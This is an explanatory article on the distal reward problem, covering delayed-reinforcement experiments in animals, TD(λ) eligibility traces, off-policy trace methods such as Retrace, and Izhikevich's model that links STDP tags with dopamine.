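# The distal reward problem: how eligibility traces and dopamine-like signals link late rewards to the actions that caused them

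## What is the distal reward problem, and why is it hard?

The distal reward problem is the difficulty of learning which earlier event caused a delayed reward when other events happen in between. Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever and a food pellet drops into a tray five seconds later. In those five seconds, the rat lets go of the lever, sniffs the wall, scratches and walks to the tray. Only the press caused the pellet to drop, but it is no longer the rat's most recent action. If the rat strengthened only its most recent action, it would learn the wrong one. If it strengthened all its recent actions equally, it would learn to scratch as much as to press. Rats do learn to press the lever under such conditions, so something in the animal must link the pellet to an action that ended seconds earlier.

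Machine learning researchers usually call the distal reward problem the credit assignment problem, because the learner must decide how much each earlier action, or each part of the learning system, contributed to an outcome. The older name comes from the psychology of animal learning, and the problem goes back to Clark Hull's work at Yale in the 1940s.

### Hull's theory and the need for closeness in time

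In 1943, Hull published a theory of learning in which rewards strengthen bonds between stimuli and responses. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a university course text, gives the theory's main formula, in which habit strength after N rewarded trials is 1 − 10^(−iN), where i is the individual animal's learning speed. In one experiment, Hull measured i as 0.0305, which puts habit strength at about three quarters of its maximum after 20 trials.

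The formula uses the number of rewarded trials but does not determine which response the reward strengthens. Hull relied on contiguity, assuming that a reward strengthens the response that has just occurred. Food relieves the body's need only after digestion, which is too late to strengthen the act of eating, so Hull identified the reinforcer with the quicker fall in the hunger drive. On this theory, reward should work only after short delays, and any learning over a long delay needs a special explanation.

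### The problem in terms of neurons

Neurons are cells that signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last a few thousandths of a second. A spike passes from a sending (presynaptic) neuron to a receiving (postsynaptic) neuron at a contact called a synapse. The strength, or weight, of a synapse is how much one spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists generally explain learning by lasting changes in these strengths.

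The best-known account of such changes is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a synapse changes when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* that reaching for an object takes seconds, while spikes take milliseconds. In most conventional Hebbian models, joint activity changes the synapse's weight immediately, and a later reward does not affect the change.

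A reward could act through a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine, acetylcholine, noradrenaline or serotonin that changes how synapses respond or learn. The neurons that release these chemicals have widely branching fibres, so a burst of dopamine reaches a great many synapses at once. The synapses that helped to produce the lever press therefore receive much the same dopamine as those involved in scratching.

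The computational neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich gave the problem its standard neural form. As Izhikevich (2007), in *Solving the Distal Reward Problem through Linkage of STDP and Dopamine Signaling*, describes it, two facts make the reward hard to trace. The firing patterns responsible for it are no longer there when it arrives, and all neurons and synapses are active during the wait. (STDP, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, is a change in a synapse that depends on the order and millisecond gap of the spikes on its two sides.)

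Each of these facts rules out an easy solution. If no neurons fired between the press and the pellet, the last neurons to have fired would be the responsible ones. If the responsible neurons kept firing until the pellet came, the reward could strengthen whatever was active at that moment. According to Izhikevich's patent on the same model, earlier work usually made one of these two assumptions. Neither suits a robot or a rat that keeps sensing and moving while it waits.

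The patent describes "most" neurons as active during the wait, while the journal article has "all", and "most" is slightly more accurate. A neuron that fires at random once a second on average, roughly the spontaneous rate that Izhikevich assumes for the cortex, has a 99.3% chance of firing at least once in five seconds. Out of a thousand such neurons, about seven would stay silent. The fact that a neuron fired at some point before the reward is therefore almost no evidence that it helped to cause the reward.

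### Temporal and structural credit assignment

The lever case contains two problems, which can occur separately. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of determining which of the rat's actions over the last five seconds brought the food. Structural credit assignment is the problem of determining which of the neurons and synapses active during the lever press produced the press.

The structural problem remains even without a delay. When food arrives at the instant of the press, some of the active neurons are moving the paw, while others are responding to the light overhead or keeping the rat upright. Delay can also cause a problem on its own. A simple computer program that stores one number for each possible action has no hidden parts to sort through, but after a late reward it still has to determine which of its past actions to credit. Brains face both problems at once, because the record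 of what happened has to last through the delay and be at the right synapses.

The number of structural choices grows very fast. Izhikevich's simulated network has 800 excitatory neurons (neurons that make others more likely to fire), and in one simulated task the reward depends on the activity of two groups of 50 of these neurons. The patent gives the number of ways to choose two such groups as more than 10^164. The correct number is closer to 10^158, but either is too many for any learner to try one by one.

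### How the candidates multiply with the delay

The temporal problem gets harder as the delay grows, because more acts could have caused the reward. The rat in the example pressed the lever and performed twelve other acts in five seconds, so there are thirteen candidate causes. If a single act is the cause and the rat keeps up the same pace, the number of candidates grows in proportion to the delay. But some rewards depend on two acts together, such as pressing a lever after pulling a chain, and a learner that cannot rule this out has to consider pairs. If any combination of acts might be the cause, each further act doubles the number of possibilities.

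| Delay | Single acts | Pairs of acts | Combinations of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 13 | 78 | 8,191 |
| 10 seconds | 25 | 300 | about 34 million |
| 30 seconds | 73 | 2,628 | about 9 × 10^21 |

Repetition shortens the list of possible causes, because the true cause precedes every reward and an irrelevant act is sometimes absent. An observer with a perfect memory could cross out any kind of act that did not occur during the wait before some reward. If scratching is irrelevant and happens at random, once every ten seconds on average, it will occur in 39% of five-second waits, and the chance that it is still on the list will drop below 5% after four rewards. It will occur in 95% of thirty-second waits, so the same reduction will take 59 rewards.

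A longer delay therefore adds more candidate causes and makes each one harder to rule out. The observer in this calculation also has advantages that no animal has. It forgets nothing, and it assumes that the true cause is present before every reward. If food sometimes arrived without that cause, ruling out an action after one absence would be a mistake, and the observer would have to keep running tallies instead.

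### What delay does to learning in animals

Hull's student C. Theodore Perin measured the effect directly in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient* (1943). He trained separate groups of animals to make a response for food that came after 0, 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds, and measured latency, the time an animal took to respond. Each group had 25 animals, except the 30-second group, which had 16. With a delay of only two seconds, latencies fell more slowly than with immediate food, and the median was still longer after 50 trials.

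When Hamilton and Wolfe made animals wait one minute outside the feeding compartment, the animals learned a maze much less readily. Two earlier experiments had seemed to show that delay hardly matters, but in both, the animal entered the feeding compartment as soon as it succeeded, and only a perforated lid kept it from eating. In Watson's experiment, which Perin describes, animals learned to dig through sawdust for food just as easily when the food came thirty seconds late. In Warden and Haas's, a five-minute wait did not slow the learning of a maze.

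Perin explained this by secondary reinforcement, in which a cue that regularly comes before food starts to act as a reward itself. The animals under the lid had to wait five minutes to eat, but they reached the compartment with the food in it immediately, so the delay that mattered for learning was close to zero. Any cue that reliably fills the gap between action and reward can have the same effect, such as the click of a feeder or the look of a particular waiting room. An experimenter who overlooks the cue will overestimate the delay an animal can bridge without one. Perin thought that even the waiting compartments in Hamilton's and Wolfe's mazes might have worked this way, since they were so close to the food in space and time.

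For a time this was the general explanation of learning over delays. Barnes, in a thesis on the subject, describes the traditional view that an animal can associate two events only if they are close together in time. On that view, apparent exceptions had to be explained by a chain of events in between, each close to the next. In 1948, G. Robert Grice tried to remove the chain. His rats chose between a black and a white alley, then waited in the same grey surroundings whichever they had chosen, so nothing they saw during the delay marked the choice as right or wrong. Learning fell off steeply with delays of only a few seconds, and at ten seconds most of the rats failed to learn the task.

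Grice's limit turned out not to be general. In 1990 Kennon Lattal and Suzanne Gleeson showed that pigeons and rats with no previous training could learn to peck a key or press a lever for food that came 30 seconds later, with no signal in between. The two tasks make different demands, which probably explains much of the gap. Grice's rats had to connect each outcome with one of two choices that they kept making in turn, whereas an animal alone with a single lever only has to press it more often. (Rats can also learn to avoid a flavour that made them ill hours later, a special case with rules of its own.)

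In a more recent experiment, *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, Cardinal and Cheung (2005) gave hungry rats two levers in the same box, one that earned a pellet for every press and one that did nothing. The food came 0, 10 or 20 seconds after the press, and both levers stayed available throughout. Among rats with intact brains, eight in each group, delay slowed learning and lowered the final rate of pressing. Even so, every group came to prefer the lever that worked.

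The programmed delay in such a task is an upper limit on the time between the animal's last press and the delivery of the reward. With a ten-second delay, a rat that presses at the start, again at three seconds and again at six will receive its first pellet at ten seconds, only four seconds after its latest press. Cardinal and Cheung therefore measured the time between each pellet and the last press before it, and how long the rat took to collect the food.

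The experiment mainly tested the role of the nucleus accumbens core, a small region deep in the brain that receives dopamine. Rats with damage there pressed more than intact rats when food was immediate, but less when it came after 10 or 20 seconds. The impairment remained after the analysis accounted for the slightly longer waits these rats had experienced. Damage inflicted after training had a similar effect, again only when the food was delayed. The groups were small, with four to seven damaged rats in each, but the pattern suggests that learning from delayed reward depends on a mechanism that learning from immediate reward does not require.

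A rat may press slowly for late food for two reasons, and these experiments do not fully separate them. It may have failed to connect the press with the pellet, which is a failure of credit assignment, or it may have made the connection but cared less about food that comes late. Cardinal and Cheung raise both possibilities for their damaged rats, which in earlier work had chosen one pellet now over four later.

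### Value, discounting and two ways across the gap

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, has exact terms for this distinction. At each step the learner is in a state, meaning its situation at that moment, and takes an action. It then finds itself in a new state and receives a reward, which is a number and very often zero. The value of a state is the total future reward expected from it, with later rewards discounted:

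V = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the one after, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9 and one-second steps, a pellet worth 1 on arrival contributes 0.59 after five steps of discounting and 0.04 after thirty.

Animals' discounting is closer to hyperbolic than to this exponential curve, steep at first and then flatter. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, reproduced that shape by combining many small learning units, each discounting exponentially at its own rate. But either kind of discounting only determines how much a late reward is worth, without identifying the action that caused it.

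One of the two basic ways to make that link is to keep a record of the past until the reward comes. If the press leaves a mark that fades over several seconds, the pellet can act on that mark after the press is over. In reinforcement learning, such a mark is called an eligibility trace, a decaying record of how recently and how strongly each state, weight or synapse was active.

The other way is to learn to predict the reward, so that a useful signal comes earlier. A rat that has learned to expect food at the click of the feeder can learn from the click, much as the animals in the early maze studies learned from entering the feeding compartment. Once the click has value, whatever reliably precedes it can acquire value too, so value moves step by step back towards the press. Temporal-difference learning is the standard algorithm of this kind. According to McClure, Li and colleagues in *Short-term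 memory traces for action bias in human reinforcement learning*, it can solve the credit assignment problem without a long record, but adding eligibility traces can make it considerably more efficient.

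## How does an eligibility trace carry credit backward in a learning algorithm?

An eligibility trace lets a learning algorithm change the value of a state after the learner has left it. The algorithm keeps one trace for each value. When an outcome is better or worse than predicted, the algorithm changes each value in proportion to its trace, so the values of states visited just before the outcome change much more than those of states visited long before.

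### From Minsky to TD(λ)

In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem for machines, using the many decisions behind a won game of chess as an example. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had already partly solved it. According to *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988), the program compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one, so it could learn from a move without waiting for the end of the game.

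The idea of a trace came from theories of the brain. In 1972 Harry Klopf, a US Air Force researcher, proposed that synapses that have just helped a neuron fire stay "eligible" for change for a short time. Whether they become stronger or weaker depends on what happens next.

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a program that learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right at each step. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, often long after the push that caused the failure. One part of the program used eligibility traces to adjust the pushes. A second part learned to predict failure, and its predictions gave the first part a signal to learn from while the pole was still up.

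Researchers had used temporal-difference prediction methods only inside larger systems, where it was hard to tell how or why they worked. Sutton studied the methods on their own, proved some of the first results about them, and named the resulting family of algorithms TD(λ).

### The temporal-difference error

Suppose a forecaster estimates each day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. She says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. Conventionally, she would learn by waiting until Saturday and comparing both forecasts with the weather. Sutton explains that in temporal-difference (TD) learning, she can use Tuesday's forecast to correct Monday's, so she gives a higher chance of rain the next time a day looks like that Monday.

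The TD error, written δ (delta), measures this difference between successive predictions and includes any reward received in between:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new state, r is the reward received on the way, and V is the learner's current estimate of a state's value. A rat that hears the feeder click may go from a state worth 0.5 to a state worth 0.9. With the discount factor γ at 1, the TD error is +0.4 although no food has arrived yet. If the click fails to come and the value drops to 0.2, the error is −0.3. (Many neuroscientists think that dopamine carries a signal of this form.)

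The simplest TD algorithm uses the error to correct only the state that the learner has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the value moves. McGill University's *Lecture 8* (2026) still presents the one-step update in this form. The update needs no memory of earlier states, but each reward directly changes the value of only one state.

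### The full algorithm

TD(λ) adds a trace, written e, for every state. All the traces are zero at the start of an episode, which is one run from a starting state to an end. After every step, the algorithm does four things:

1. It computes the TD error δ from the reward and the values of the old and new states.
2. It multiplies every trace by γλ.
3. It adds 1 to the trace of the state that the learner has just left.
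4. It changes the value of every state x by αδe(x), which is the learning rate times the TD error times that state's trace.

All the states receive the same TD error, much as many synapses receive the same burst of dopamine. Their value estimates change by different amounts because their traces differ.

The trace-decay parameter λ (lambda) ranges from 0 to 1. When λ is 0, every earlier trace disappears at once and the algorithm becomes one-step TD, or TD(0). When λ is 1, traces shrink only by the discount factor γ, so a state visited five steps before a reward gets credit for that reward discounted over five steps. When γλ is 0.9, a trace has a time constant of about 9.5 steps, and less than 1% of it is left after 44 steps. A program can save work by ignoring traces that small.

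Many tasks have too many states for a table of values. A program can instead describe each state by a list of features, such as the angle of the pole and the speed of the cart, and compute the value by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Each weight then has its own trace. In the third step, the trace rises by the amount the prediction would change per unit change in that weight. A weight that did not affect recent predictions has a trace of zero and does not change, so the traces address structural as well as temporal credit assignment.

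The same method works for actions if the program stores a value and a trace for each state-action pair. Suppose such a program wanders through a maze and reaches the goal for the first time. A one-step method raises only the value of the last move, whereas a method with traces raises the value of every move on the path, with the largest increases near the goal.

### A ten-state chain

Suppose a learner starts in state 1 of a row of ten and moves forward one state at each step. It receives a reward of 1 as it leaves state 10, which ends the episode. With γ at 1, the true value of every state is 1. The learner's estimates all start at 0, and its learning rate is 0.1.

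Under one-step TD, every error in the first episode is zero until the last step, when it is 1. The value of state 10 rises to 0.1, and no other value changes. In the second episode, the step from state 9 to state 10 produces an error of 0.1, which raises the value of state 9 to 0.01. The effect of the reward moves back one state per episode. It reaches state 1 in episode 10 and raises that state's value by one ten-billionth.

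With λ set to 0.9, the traces when the first reward arrives are 1 for state 10, 0.9 for state 9, and 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 0.39, for state 1. The same TD error of 1 therefore changes all ten values in the first episode.

| State | Trace when the first reward arrives | Value after episode 1 with traces | First episode in which one-step TD changes the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 1 |
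| 9 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.039 | 10 |

The advantage lasts beyond the first episode. The value of state 1 reaches half its true level after 15 episodes with λ at 0.9 and after 7 with λ at 1, compared with 97 under one-step TD. This chain has no randomness, however, and long traces have a drawback when outcomes vary.

A trace records how recently something happened, which is only a rough guide to whether it mattered. Suppose a rat presses a lever five seconds before a pellet arrives and scratches one second before. If traces fall by 10% each second, the scratch has a trace of 0.9 and the press has a trace of 0.59, so the scratch gets more credit. Later experience has to correct this, as when the rat scratches again and no food follows, making the TD error negative and lowering the value of scratching.

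### Looking forward and looking backward

The traces in TD(λ) compute a well-defined average. We can identify it by asking what the value of a state should move towards.

One answer is the full return, the discounted sum of all the rewards that followed the state. Another is the one-step return, which is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Between these extremes, the learner can count n actual rewards and then use its estimate for the rest:

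G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The λ-return is a weighted average of the returns of all lengths:

G^λ = (1 − λ) × (G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …)

With λ at 0.9, the one-step return has 10% of the weight, the two-step return 9% and the three-step return 8.1%. If the episode ends, the full return gets the remaining weight. Researchers call this the forward view, because the learner would have to look ahead from each state to the rewards that follow it.

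The forward view gives the same answer for the ten-state chain. In the first episode, the one- to nine-step returns for state 1 are all zero, because they contain no reward and end in a state whose estimated value is zero. Together they have 61% of the weight. The full return equals 1 and has the other 39%, so the λ-return is 0.39, which is also the trace of state 1 when the reward arrives.

The match holds in general, as long as the values stay fixed during the episode. The λ-return from one state contains the λ-return from the next:

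G^λ(s) = r + γ[(1 − λ)V(s′) + λG^λ(s′)]

Subtracting V(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

G^λ(s) − V(s) = δ + γλ[G^λ(s′) − V(s′)]

The bracket on the right has the same form as the left side, one step later. Replacing it again and again leaves a sum of TD errors, in which each error counts γλ times as much as the one before:

G^λ(s) − V(s) = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

In a three-step episode, each state's total change is α times the sum along its row of this table, after multiplying every entry by the TD error at the top of its column:

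| | δ₁ | δ₂ | δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 1 | γλ | (γλ)² |
| Second state | 0 | 1 | γλ |
| Third state | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The forward view works along the rows, collecting for each state all the errors that follow it. The backward view works down the columns, sending each error to all the earlier states as soon as the error occurs. The entries in a column are the traces at that moment. Both views add up the same entries, so they produce the same total change.

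Sutton proved the original version of this result for λ = 1 without discounting. The difference between a prediction and the final outcome is the sum of the changes in prediction along the way. TD(1) therefore makes the same total correction per episode as a standard method that waits for the outcome and then corrects every prediction. The standard method must store every observation until the end, while TD(1) needs only a running sum. Sutton calculated that, for episodes of up to M steps, TD(1) often needs only 1/M of the memory and peak computing speed that the standard method does.

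### What happens when a state comes round again

The proof above assumes that the values change only at the end of an episode. In normal use, TD(λ) changes them after every step, so the later TD errors depend on the changed values. The forward and backward views still give nearly the same updates when the learning rate is small, but with a larger learning rate they can differ greatly if the learner keeps returning to the same state.

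*True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a large trace makes the estimated value overshoot. A learner stays in a single state for a number of steps and then leaves with a reward of 1, so the state's true value is 1. With γ and λ both at 1, each step adds 1 to the trace and nothing reduces it, so after 30 steps the trace is 30. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated value jumps from 0 to 3. A second episode of the same length takes it to −3, and a third takes it to 9.

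Traces that add up in this way are called accumulating traces. An older remedy, the replacing trace, resets the trace to 1 at each visit. This stops the value from overshooting, but the learner gains no more from 30 steps in the state than from one.

Replacing traces have a further weakness when states share features. In another example from van Seijen and colleagues, two successive states have true values of 2 and 0, but both are represented by the same single feature, so the learner has to give them the same value. Accumulating traces reach the best compromise, 1, when λ is 1. Replacing traces cannot reach it because the shared feature is active at every step and resets the trace each time, which makes the algorithm behave like one-step TD at any setting of λ.

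True online TD(λ), which van Seijen and Sutton introduced in 2014, removes the mismatch between the forward and backward views. It is based on a forward-view method that goes back to the start of the episode after every step and redoes all the updates with the rewards seen so far. That method is too slow to use directly, but true online TD(λ) computes exactly the same values at every step, at any learning rate α, without redoing the updates. It makes a small correction to the value update and uses a new kind of trace, the dutch trace. When the learner revisits a state, a dutch trace multiplies what is left of the old trace by 1 − α before adding 1.

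| Kind of trace | Rule at each visit, after the normal decay | Trace after 30 steps in one state (γλ = 1, α = 0.1) | Value after the reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating | Add 1 | 30 | 3.00 |
| Replacing | Set to 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Dutch | Multiply by 1 − α, then add 1 | 9.6 | 0.96 |

Van Seijen and colleagues compared the methods on randomly generated prediction tasks, on signals from a prosthetic arm and on an Atari video game. The true online versions often learned faster than the others and never learned more slowly. They need no extra memory but in some cases take nearly twice as much computing time.

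The repair makes no difference when the learner never returns to a state within an episode, as in the ten-state chain, where all three kinds of trace give identical results. The exact match with the forward view holds only when the value is a weighted sum of features. The relation between weights and predictions is more complicated in a neural network, so dutch traces are not available there and accumulating traces remain in use.

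### Why traces should be neither too short nor too long

With short traces, a learner relies on its own value estimates, which are wrong at first. If it overestimates the next state's value, it will also overestimate the current state's. This systematic error is called bias. With long traces, the learner relies on the rewards that actually followed, which removes the bias. But those rewards also reflect every chance event later in the episode, most of which had nothing to do with the state in question. These events cause scatter from one episode to the next, called variance.

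Sutton illustrates the problem with a board game. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to a position known to lose 90% of the time, but this time the player happens to win. A method that learns only from the final outcome will rate the unfamiliar position as good, while a TD method will rate it as bad because it leads to a bad position. The TD rating is probably right.

Sutton also describes a case in which the TD method does worse. The bad position could always lead to a win when the player reaches it from the unfamiliar one, because of a feature of the game missing from the learner's description. The final outcome would then be the better guide to the unfamiliar position's value. Long traces are therefore useful when the learner's states omit something important about the past, as well as when rewards are late.

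To calculate the trade-off for the ten-state chain, suppose each of the ten rewards varies randomly with a variance of 1, and the learner's estimates for states 2 to 10 are all too high by 3. The table shows how far the λ-return for state 1 would then be from the true value. The last column is the squared bias plus the variance.

| λ | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
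| 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With these numbers, the intermediate setting is better than both extremes. The best λ would be lower if the estimates were more accurate and higher if they were less so. It can therefore change as learning proceeds, although most algorithms keep λ constant.

When the learner uses features instead of a table, some of the bias may be permanent, because no choice of weights fits every state. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that the long-run mean squared error of TD(λ) is at most (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that the features allow. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 10 times the smallest error for one-step TD (λ = 0) and 1.9 times for λ = 0.9. The limit describes the worst case after unlimited experience, so it leaves out the variance that slows learning with long traces.

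### The random-walk experiments

Sutton tested the effect of λ on a task simple enough that the correct answers are known. A walk starts in the middle of a row of seven positions and moves left or right at random until it reaches an end. The right end counts as 1 and the left end as 0, and the learner predicts the outcome from each of the five positions in between. The correct predictions are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and averaged the errors over them.

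In the first experiment, the learner went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing. One-step TD gave the smallest error, and the method with λ at 1 gave the largest. This was surprising because the method with λ at 1 best fits the outcomes in the training set. But a good fit to the outcomes of only ten walks doesn't guarantee good predictions of future walks. One-step TD converges to the predictions that would be correct if the moves between positions were exactly as frequent as they were in the training set, so it uses information from the middle of each walk that the final outcome leaves out.

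In the second experiment, the learner saw each walk only once and started with every prediction at 0.5. With the learning rate chosen separately for each λ, the best λ was about 0.3 and the worst was again 1. One-step TD did slightly worse than the best setting because, as in the ten-state chain, it is slow to carry an outcome back to earlier positions. Repeating the same walks had made up for this slowness, since each repetition carried the outcome back another step.

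An intermediate λ also did best in experiments on a random walk with 19 positions, on pole balancing, and on a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Performance usually fell sharply as λ approached 1. The best value varied from task to task, and no theory gives it in advance. Traces can also be left out when new data are easy to get, as from a fast simulator. A simple one-step method may then learn more per hour of computing, even though it learns less from each step.

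### Learning from another policy's data

So far the learner has been evaluating the policy it follows. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In off-policy learning, the learner evaluates one policy (the target policy) while following another (the behaviour policy). Learners often need to do this, for instance when they are exploring or learning from old records of what they did before they improved.

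Traces cause trouble here because they connect an early action to everything that happens afterwards. Suppose a rat is learning the value of pressing a lever and then doing whatever is best. It presses the lever, explores an unfamiliar corner, and gets a shock. The trace of the press is still high, so the shock lowers the value of pressing. But a rat that did whatever was best after the press would have stayed out of the corner, so the shock is evidence about the corner rather than the lever.

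Christopher Watkins proposed a solution in his 1989 thesis, which also introduced Q-learning, a method that learns the values of the best policy while following a different one. In Watkins's Q(λ), traces decay as usual while the learner takes the action it currently rates highest (the greedy action). When it takes any other action, all earlier traces drop to zero.

Cutting the traces after a non-greedy action prevents misplaced credit but often makes them very short. In a task as long as the ten-state chain, the first action's trace must last through nine more choices before the reward. It will do so in 39% of episodes if the learner takes a non-greedy action one time in ten, but in only 4% if it does so three times in ten. Peng's Q(λ), a rival method from the 1990s, leaves the traces uncut, which introduces some bias. According to *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement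 Learning* (2023), it often learns faster than Watkins's version.

A different approach, importance sampling, multiplies the trace at every step by the ratio π/μ, where π is the probability of the action under the target policy and μ is its probability under the behaviour policy. This gives the right answer on average, but the product of the ratios can vary widely between episodes. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and the target policy always takes the first. The ratio is 2 for the first action and 0 for the second. After ten choices, the product is 1,024 in one episode out of 1,024 and zero in all the others. The learner would almost always learn nothing, and on rare occasions would make an enormous change.

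Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, showed that, apart from the usual discount γ, several methods differ only in the factor by which they multiply the trace at each step. They then proposed a new algorithm, Retrace, whose factor is λ times the smaller of π/μ and 1. The table compares the methods with λ at 1 after ten choices between two actions. In the first case, both policies choose each action with probability 1/2. In the other two, the behaviour policy still does so, but the target policy always takes the first action.

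| Method | Factor per step | Both policies toss a coin | Target always takes the first action, and the learner did so all ten times | Same target, but the learner took the second action once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π/μ | 1 | 1,024 | 0 |
| No cutting | λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree backup | λπ | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrace | λ × min(1, π/μ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the older methods has a drawback that Retrace avoids. The product in importance sampling can grow extremely large. Leaving the traces uncut is safe only when the two policies are similar or λ is small. When learning the best policy with γ at 0.99, the known guarantee requires λ below about 0.005 in the worst case, which leaves almost no trace. Tree backup, a method from 2000, is safe for any pair of policies, but it cuts traces even when the policies are identical and no correction is needed. Retrace keeps the full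 trace in that case. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) confirms that the cap at 1 prevents an exponentially large factor in the variance and that Retrace cuts traces less than tree backup does.

Munos and colleagues also proved that, with any factor between zero and π/μ, each round of updates reduces the largest error in the values to at most γ times its previous size, on average over possible episodes and whatever the two policies are. Cutting the traces immediately gives a reduction close to this guaranteed minimum, and longer traces can reduce the error much faster. They used a related result to give the first proof that Watkins's Q(λ) converges to the correct values, which had been an open question since 1989. The proofs apply to values stored in a table and need some technical conditions. With features or neural networks, off-policy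 TD learning can still make the values grow without limit.

Retrace worked well with a neural network on 60 Atari games. The network learned from short sequences of stored play, most of which came from older policies. Retrace had the best score on 30 of the games and tree backup on 15. Both learned much faster at first than ordinary Q-learning, which has no traces, and stayed ahead. They did best with λ at 1, unlike the learners in the random-walk experiments. The short sequences and the cuts already limited how far back credit could go, which may explain why a lower λ did not help.

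Retrace loses much of its advantage when the target policy is strictly greedy. *TBQ(σ)* (2019) points out that Retrace and tree backup are then identical. The target policy takes the greedy action with probability 1 and every other action with probability 0, so both methods keep the trace after a greedy action and erase it after any other, as Watkins's Q(λ) does. Munos and colleagues recommend a target policy that still explores a little and becomes greedy only gradually, so that fewer actions cut the traces.

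A related problem is that all these methods decide on each cut separately. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* notes that once a factor of zero has erased a trace, no later factor can restore it. A series of moderate reductions can also make a trace much smaller than it needs to be. The paper therefore analyses methods that consider the whole sequence of actions and reduce a trace only when its overall size would otherwise become too large.

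## How can one dopamine signal pick out the right synapses seconds later?

A burst of dopamine can strengthen the right synapses if they still carry a record of the activity that led to the reward. In Izhikevich's 2007 model, each synapse can carry its own eligibility trace, or synaptic tag. All the synapses receive the same dopamine, but it changes only the tagged ones. The model needs a rule for which activity leaves a tag because, unlike TD(λ), it does not start with a list of the states or features that might matter.

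### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

The rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a synapse becomes stronger (potentiation) if the presynaptic neuron fires shortly before the postsynaptic neuron, and weaker (depression) if the order is reversed. The order matters because a presynaptic spike that arrives just before the postsynaptic neuron fires may have helped cause the firing, while one that arrives just after cannot have.

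The effect shrinks quickly as the gap between the spikes grows. *Example* (Dumas, 2018), a short program that reproduces the model for two neurons, uses a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so a gap of 10 milliseconds has 61% of the maximum effect and a gap of 50 milliseconds has 8%.

Ordinary STDP changes the synapse's strength immediately. Izhikevich's model instead adds the change to the tag, which doesn't affect the synapse's strength until dopamine arrives.

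### The equations

The tag c, the dopamine concentration d and the synaptic strength s all change over time. Each synapse has its own c and s, but all synapses share the same d.

dc/dt = −c/τ_c + (a jump at each pair of spikes, set by STDP)

dd/dt = −d/τ_d + (dopamine released)

ds/dt = c × d

When the two neurons fire close together, the tag c jumps up or down depending on the order of the spikes. It then decays with a time constant τ_c of 1 second, while dopamine decays with a time constant τ_d of 0.2 seconds. The synapse's strength changes at a rate equal to c times the dopamine level, so it stays the same if either is zero. If c is negative, dopamine weakens the synapse.

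Izhikevich chose the simplest equations that captured the idea, because the chemistry was unknown. The tag could stand for the activation of an enzyme involved in plasticity, or for some other slow process. When he proposed the model, there was no direct experimental evidence for or against it.

A reward raises dopamine by 0.5 micromolar, from a baseline of only 0.002. If a tag has size c₀ when it forms and the reward comes T seconds later, integrating c × d gives the resulting change in strength:

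Δs = 0.5 × c₀ × e^(−T) / (1/τ_c + 1/τ_d) = 0.083 × c₀ × e^(−T)

Even if no reward comes, baseline dopamine also changes the synapse's strength slightly, by 0.002 × c₀ over the whole life of the tag. The last column of the table compares the two effects.

| Delay to reward | Tag remaining | Change due to the reward, relative to the change due to baseline dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 42 times |
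| 1 second | 37% | 15 times |
| 2 seconds | 14% | 5.6 times |
| 3 seconds | 5% | 2.1 times |
| 5 seconds | 0.7% | 0.3 times |

The model therefore works best for delays of up to about three seconds. If a rat presses a lever five seconds before its pellet arrives, the reward has less effect on the tagged synapses than baseline dopamine does.

### Why other firing does not erase the tag

The neurons on both sides of a tagged synapse keep firing while the animal waits for the reward. According to Izhikevich, this firing altered the traces at every synapse in earlier spiking models. In his model, a spike noticeably changes the tag only if the other neuron fires at nearly the same moment.

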